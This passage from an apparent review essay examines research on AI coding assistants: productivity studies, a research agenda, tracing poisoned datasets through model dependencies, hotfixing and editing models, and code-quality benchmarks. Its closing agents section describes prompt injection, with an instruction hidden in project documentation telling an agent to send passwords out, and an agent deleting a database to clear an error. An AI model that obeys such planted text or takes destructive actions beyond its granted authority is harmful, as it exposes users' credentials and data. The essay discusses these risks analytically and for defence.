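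Hussein Mozannar and colleagues observed 21 programmers working with Copilot. The programmers spent 34.3% of the session checking and editing its suggestions, and more than half of their time on activities related to Copilot.

These findings are compatible. If a task takes an hour without Copilot and 40 minutes with it, a programmer who spends 34.3% of those 40 minutes (about 14 minutes) checking and editing still finishes 20 minutes sooner. Mozannar and colleagues measured how programmers divided their time while using Copilot, but they had no comparison group, so their figure doesn't show whether Copilot saved time overall.

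Other studies give better reasons for doubt. Vaithilingam and colleagues found that participants had trouble understanding, editing and debugging Copilot's code, which made them less effective. Saki Imai found that people using Copilot added more lines of code but later deleted more of them. If productivity is measured by the amount of code worth keeping rather than the number of lines added, their advantage was smaller and may have disappeared.

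Opinion surveys can measure how productive programmers feel. Albert Ziegler and colleagues analysed 2,631 survey responses from Copilot users and found that the share of suggestions people accepted was a better predictor of this feeling than whether the accepted code stayed in the program. Feeling productive has some value, but a programmer could accept many suggestions, feel productive and still spend the next day repairing the code.

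The type of task probably matters too. A small web server is a favourable test for Copilot, because the programmer starts from nothing and the requirements are clear. In a large existing project, a suggestion also has to fit code the tool may not have processed, and mistakes may only show up later. Experience could increase or reduce the benefit, because a beginner has more to gain from ready-made code but is less able to spot its faults. Students who spoke to James Prather and colleagues found such tools useful, but worried about relying on them too much and understanding less of their own code.

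Yang and colleagues identified two gaps in this research. Most studies covered code completion and chatbots, so little was known about the usability of other tools, such as vulnerability detectors. Researchers had also suggested many design improvements, but few had built and tested them. One exception was Vaithilingam and colleagues, who explored 19 designs and added two new interfaces to Microsoft's Visual Studio. People used the tool significantly more afterwards, which suggests that they preferred the new interfaces but does not show that they got more done.

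These studies had mixed results. Copilot made at least one short, self-contained task much quicker, but other studies found problems with checking, understanding and keeping the code. A team can experience both effects at once, and whether it gains overall will depend on how much of its work resembles that task.

These figures also don't carry over to the coding agents of 2026. The programmers in the survey's studies mostly judged one suggestion at a time, whereas an agent may edit many files before anyone looks at the result. An agent could save the programmer far more writing, but it leaves a larger and less familiar change to check. A good test of an agent would measure the time until a change is working and accepted, plus any time spent repairing it later.

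## The research agenda and what has been done about it

Yang and colleagues end the survey with twelve research opportunities, grouped under three views of how to develop a model for code.

### Three views and twelve items

Models with different architectures share many of the same faults, and Yang, Lo and colleagues infer from this that the training data plays a large part. This data-centric view is clearly right for some faults, since a model can't leak a password it never encountered. It is less convincing for others, such as sensitivity to renamed variables, because most of these models are transformers that learned by predicting tokens, and that common design could also be responsible.

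The reason for the human-centric view is that a person usually decides what to do with a model's output. For example, someone who receives a vulnerability warning needs enough information to judge whether it is real. The system-centric view treats the model as one part of a product, which its developers also have to protect, update and pay for.

| View | Item | What the authors propose |
|---|---|---|
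| Data-centric | Quality | Remove duplicated, vulnerable and mislabelled code |
| Data-centric | Auditing | Search the data for poisoned examples and private information |
| Data-centric | Augmentation | Add synthetic or transformed examples |
| Data-centric | Transparency | Record which models and datasets depend on which |
| Human-centric | Usability factors | Study how response time, accuracy and interface design affect users |
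| Human-centric | Trust | Show explanations and confidence scores beside suggestions |
| Human-centric | Personalisation | Adapt suggestions to a user's habits while protecting their data |
| Human-centric | Usability benchmarks | Test tools automatically with AI models that imitate developers |
| System-centric | Attack resistance | Check inputs, audit data, train on adversarial examples, restrict access |
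| System-centric | Operations | Track versions, monitor performance, repair faults quickly |
| System-centric | Efficiency | Compress models and update them without full retraining |
| System-centric | Law and ethics | Respect copyright and privacy, reduce bias, settle who is accountable for generated code |

Some of these items are concrete enough to test. Researchers could check whether a dependency record lets people trace a poisoned dataset, and whether quick repairs and simulated developers work. Data auditing is also testable, but it relies on detectors that still miss many poisoned examples. Much of the system-centric list, including encryption, load balancing and incident plans, is good practice for any online service.

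A better goal for the agenda item on trust would be for users to trust correct suggestions more than incorrect ones, since greater trust only helps if the tool is reliable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure programs, yet were more likely to think their programs were secure.

### Tracing models and datasets

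A dependency record would make it easier to trace poisoned data. For example, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts codeparrot-small-code-to-text. Its developers fine-tuned an earlier model on a dataset derived from a second dataset, which was a parsed version of a third. If an attacker had poisoned the third dataset, someone who downloaded the finished model would have to follow three links to discover the connection. With a complete record, an investigator could start from the poisoned dataset and list every model that depends on it, or start from a faulty model and list the datasets to inspect.

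Yang, Shi and colleagues built a map of this kind in *Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code* (2024). In August 2023 they found 1,566 models on Hugging Face with "code" in the name of the model or its owner. Two of the researchers read the documentation and confirmed that 320 were models for code. They rejected 85 and could not classify the other 1,161 because the documentation was missing or too thin. The team found 46 more models for code by following links from the confirmed models and their datasets.

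The map has 366 models, 73 datasets and 495 dependencies, of which 435 connect two models and 60 connect a model to a dataset. The researchers had to work out the links between models by hand because only two models had their base model listed in machine-readable form.

A tool for tracing backdoors from model to model would need to distinguish between kinds of link, or it would raise many false alarms. In 205 cases, one model was a fine-tuned version of another and may well inherit its faults. In 84, the developers had copied only the architecture and trained the new model from scratch, so no learned behaviour could pass between them. In another 49, the documentation was too vague to tell.

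The map's gaps are a bigger problem. The researchers couldn't classify about three-quarters of the models they first found, and they recorded so few links to datasets that an investigator could easily miss most of the models affected by a poisoned dataset. Language models can reduce the labour but can't supply missing documentation. By September 2024 the same search returned 10,324 models, of which 3,918 had no documentation page. GPT-4o mini went through the rest in three minutes for $3.16 and identified 5,407 as models for code. The larger GPT-4o named the right base model 88% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all three links in a chain right only about two-thirds of the time.

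Even complete documentation of models and datasets would not show every way a flaw can spread. In *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024), Wang, Zhao and colleagues also count computing resources, development tools and finished applications as part of the supply chain. A faulty data-cleaning tool, for example, could damage many datasets that have no recorded connection to one another.

The map is also relevant to the agenda's legal item. Well over half of the 366 models had no licence information (the paper gives both 211 and 220). Yang, Shi and colleagues found no incompatible licences among models that depend on each other, but this is weak reassurance because they could compare only licences that developers had stated, and their compatibility table was not designed for the special licences that some AI developers write. A company that builds on a model with no stated licence risks the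 owner adding restrictive terms later. In the survey, Yang, Lo and colleagues also call for ways to ensure that generated code complies with the copyright in training code, which is a separate issue, but they do not propose one.

### Repairing a model without retraining it

A model trained before programmers fixed a bug may keep writing that bug for years. Retraining is slow and expensive, so Yang and Lo (2024), in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, borrowed the idea of a hotfix from software maintenance, where it means a small, temporary patch that quickly deals with one urgent problem.

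They tested the idea on two small models from the CodeGen family, with 350 million and 2 billion parameters, and a collection of 16,899 one-statement bugs with their fixes. They trained on 80% of the examples and tested on a separate 10%, asking for ten completions of each. Before the hotfix, the smaller model wrote the known buggy line 2,943 times and the corrected line 1,829 times.

The hotfix itself was a LoRA correction, which leaves the original parameters alone. If L_fix is the model's average error in predicting the fixed code and L_bug is its average error on the buggy code, training minimised:

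(L_fix + L_fix / (L_fix + L_bug)) / 2

Both terms shrink as the model gets better at predicting the fix. The fraction also shrinks as the buggy code becomes less likely, but with diminishing returns. If L_fix stays at 1, raising L_bug from 1 to 3 cuts the fraction from 0.5 to 0.25, and raising it from 3 to 9 cuts it only to 0.1. This limit matters because when Yang and Lo simply pushed L_bug as high as possible, the models stopped producing meaningful code.

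With the combined formula, the smaller model wrote 44% fewer known bugs and more than twice as many known fixes. Prompting alone, with a comment that described the correct code, reduced the bugs by less than 8%. However, about two-thirds of the hotfixed model's outputs matched neither the bug nor the fix, and the study doesn't show how many of those were correct.

A second hotfix taught the models to replace email addresses with a placeholder. It took five minutes and 640 examples, and it reduced the smaller model's leaks from about 1,700 addresses in 20,000 outputs to about 12.

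Yang and Lo's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that hotfixing does not harm the models' general ability. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, the share solved within 100 attempts fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the smaller model and from 32.9% to 31.1% for the larger one. This happened even with an extra term in the formula to limit side effects. The falls weren't statistically significant, but a test with so few problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. Both models also became worse at predicting ordinary code.

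Later researchers have concentrated on a related problem, in which a library changes its API (the functions that other programs can call) and the model keeps using the old version. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) includes two requirements for any repair in its task definition. The edited model should give the right answer for the input being corrected, and its output for every unrelated input should be the same as the original model's.

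In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to meet both requirements by changing very little of the model. In their example, a library has removed the `loop` parameter from its `wait_for` function. The model still supplies the parameter, so it writes a comma where it should close the bracket. The repair only has to make the closing bracket more likely than the comma.

To choose where to intervene, they score each neuron in the layers that can carry the change:

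score = the sum over the wrong tokens of | k × (c · w) / s |

Here k is how active the neuron is, w is the vector it adds to the model's internal state, c is the direction that separates the right token from the wrong one, and s is a scaling factor. A small change to w in a high-scoring neuron strongly affects the choice between the two tokens. The method then solves a small set of linear equations to correct all the wrong tokens together.

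On Python and Rust tasks, three models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters passed 66.7% of the time after repair, up from 20.1% before it. The best rival method reached 48.4%. Each repair took 2.7 seconds. Side effects on unrelated code were small for the two larger models but greater for the smallest.

This is faster and more precise than a hotfix, but the test is narrow. The researchers gave the method a correct solution to each task, then posed the same task again without the description of the new API. A maintainer would want the model to use the new API in other programs and to absorb hundreds of such changes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that large numbers of edits damage a model's general abilities. The benchmark in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) replaces real APIs with altered versions and checks whether edits carry over to new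 problems and survive further updates.

### Simulated users

Usability studies need human participants, so they are slow and costly to repeat for every new version of a tool. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest a benchmark in which AI models simulate developers. The closest work they found was a study by Druga and Otero, who gave GPT-4 a set of 22 projects written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners, and had people assess its help. That study replaced the live interaction but did not simulate the user's behaviour.

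A usability benchmark would need simulated developers who respond as real ones do. Researchers could test them by repeating a trial with known human results, such as Peng's comparison of programmers with and without Copilot. But a model that can write the whole program is a poor substitute for someone who needs help with it, and its training data may have included the published result. A fairer test would give people and simulations the same new task. It should also compare their mistakes, because the two groups could have the same average completion time even if only the people accepted faulty suggestions out of haste. Without this evidence, a high score might show only that the coding assistant works well with another model.

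### Rating the code as well as the model

A more basic limit of the survey's framework is that most of its properties describe the model, while users also care about the quality of the code they receive. For example, the survey's efficiency measures cover how fast the model runs, but a fast model can write slow programs. Kadam cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's programs took, on average, 3.12 times as long to run as human solutions.

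Security has the same gap. The survey opens with the finding that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues generated those 1,689 programs with an early version of Copilot, from scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses, so the figure does not estimate how often everyday code is vulnerable. In Kadam's 2026 tests of current models, leading coding agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from the SusVibes benchmark. That figure is a share of all tasks and counts insecure code only if it worked, so it is not directly comparable with the Copilot figure. Unless the agents solved every task, more than four in ten of their working solutions were insecure.

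Maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later, is not one of the six properties, but it was a leading concern in two industry workshops that Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) held for *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*. The workshops had only 15 participants, three of whom also wrote the paper. In the 109 studies the team reviewed, security received the most attention and maintainability considerably less. The team suggests that researchers favour qualities that existing tools can measure.

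Their own experiment shows how difficult the measurement is. They asked three models to fix real software issues and examined the 17 that all three had solved. A code scanner made between 414 and 423 maintainability recommendations for each model's patches and 30 for the human ones. But a single rule, against circular imports between files, accounts for at least 360 of each model's total. DeepSeek's patches were also slightly shorter than the human ones. A few circular imports, or a quirk of scanning the whole repository, could explain most of the difference.

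The team then asked the models to improve particular qualities. With a prompt about security, GPT-4o produced working patches for only 2 of the 17 issues. With a prompt about speed, all ten of its working patches ran faster than before, but this result is doubtful because conditions on the test machine may have changed between the two rounds. On one issue, the test time fell from 38.81 seconds to 14.06 with the speed prompt, but it also fell to 13.98 with the maintainability prompt.

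Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, tested larger pieces of work. They gave 16 models short descriptions of 38 existing Python projects and had them write each application in one pass. The eleven standard models passed an average of 33.98% of the functional tests, and no model passed more than 45%. The average non-functional score was higher, at 52.25%. It combines maintainability (M), security (S), robustness (Rb), efficiency (E) and resource use (Ru):

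score = 0.36M + 0.24S + 0.16Rb + 0.12E + 0.12Ru

The two averages are not directly comparable. The formula for M gives only 0.5 to code that is as maintainable as the original project, so the original would score 82%, not 100%. The security part may also favour programs that do very little, because a scanner has less to flag in them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97% for security and Gemini 3 Pro 77%, although Gemini's programs passed many more functional tests.

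The functional scores also depend on the set-up. Clearer descriptions raised GPT-5.2's score from 41.8% to 49.7%. The newest models in the study are about a year old and, unlike agents, they could not run their code and revise it repeatedly. The study gives good reason to test whole applications, but its averages are a poor guide to what a programmer can get from an agent in late 2026.

Many researchers have proposed ways to improve generated code, but Kadam's October 2026 review gives reason to doubt much of their evidence. Only 70 of the 628 studies it covers measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also re-ran 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, and compared them with best-of-n, a simple alternative that generates several programs and keeps the one ranked first automatically. On the quality each technique was meant to improve, 51 did better than a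 single attempt. Compared with best-of-n, 22 were clearly worse and only one was clearly better, and chance alone would produce one or two apparent winners in 66 comparisons with 95% intervals.

Much of the reported progress may therefore come from using more computation, and some may come from optimising for the measuring tool. In a separate comparison on four models, repeatedly feeding a code scanner's warnings back to the model reduced the number of warnings, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower every time. Kadam worked alone and used a language model to help screen the studies, and the ranking of 66 techniques could differ on other models. Still, the comparison sets a reasonable minimum standard for new techniques, which should beat best-of-n with the same amount of computation.

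### Agents

Yang, Lo and colleagues had in mind tools that suggest code and leave the decision to a person. An agent can run commands, change files and use a programmer's accounts, so it can do harm before anyone reads its output. For instance, it might delete a database to get rid of an error, even with no attacker involved. None of the survey's six properties covers whether a model stays within the authority its user gave it.

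Agents also read files that strangers may have written. An attacker could hide an instruction in a project's documentation telling the agent to send passwords to an outside address. In 2024, Wang, Zhao and colleagues listed this attack, called prompt injection, along with vulnerable autonomous agents, among the security problems that language models had added to those of ordinary software. The survey defines security as resistance to manipulation, which is broad enough to include prompt injection. But the attacks it covers under security mostly involve poisoned training data, and cleaning that data would not stop an instruction that arrives while the agent is working.

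Code quality can also decline over long tasks. Kadam describes a benchmark on which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure deteriorated. Instructions to write good code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. Testing one suggestion at a time would miss this decline.

The closest the agenda comes to addressing these problems is a brief recommendation, in its discussion of attack resistance, for strict access control. For an agent, this would mean limiting which files, commands and accounts it can use, and requiring a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. These limits can reduce the damage when the model makes a bad decision.
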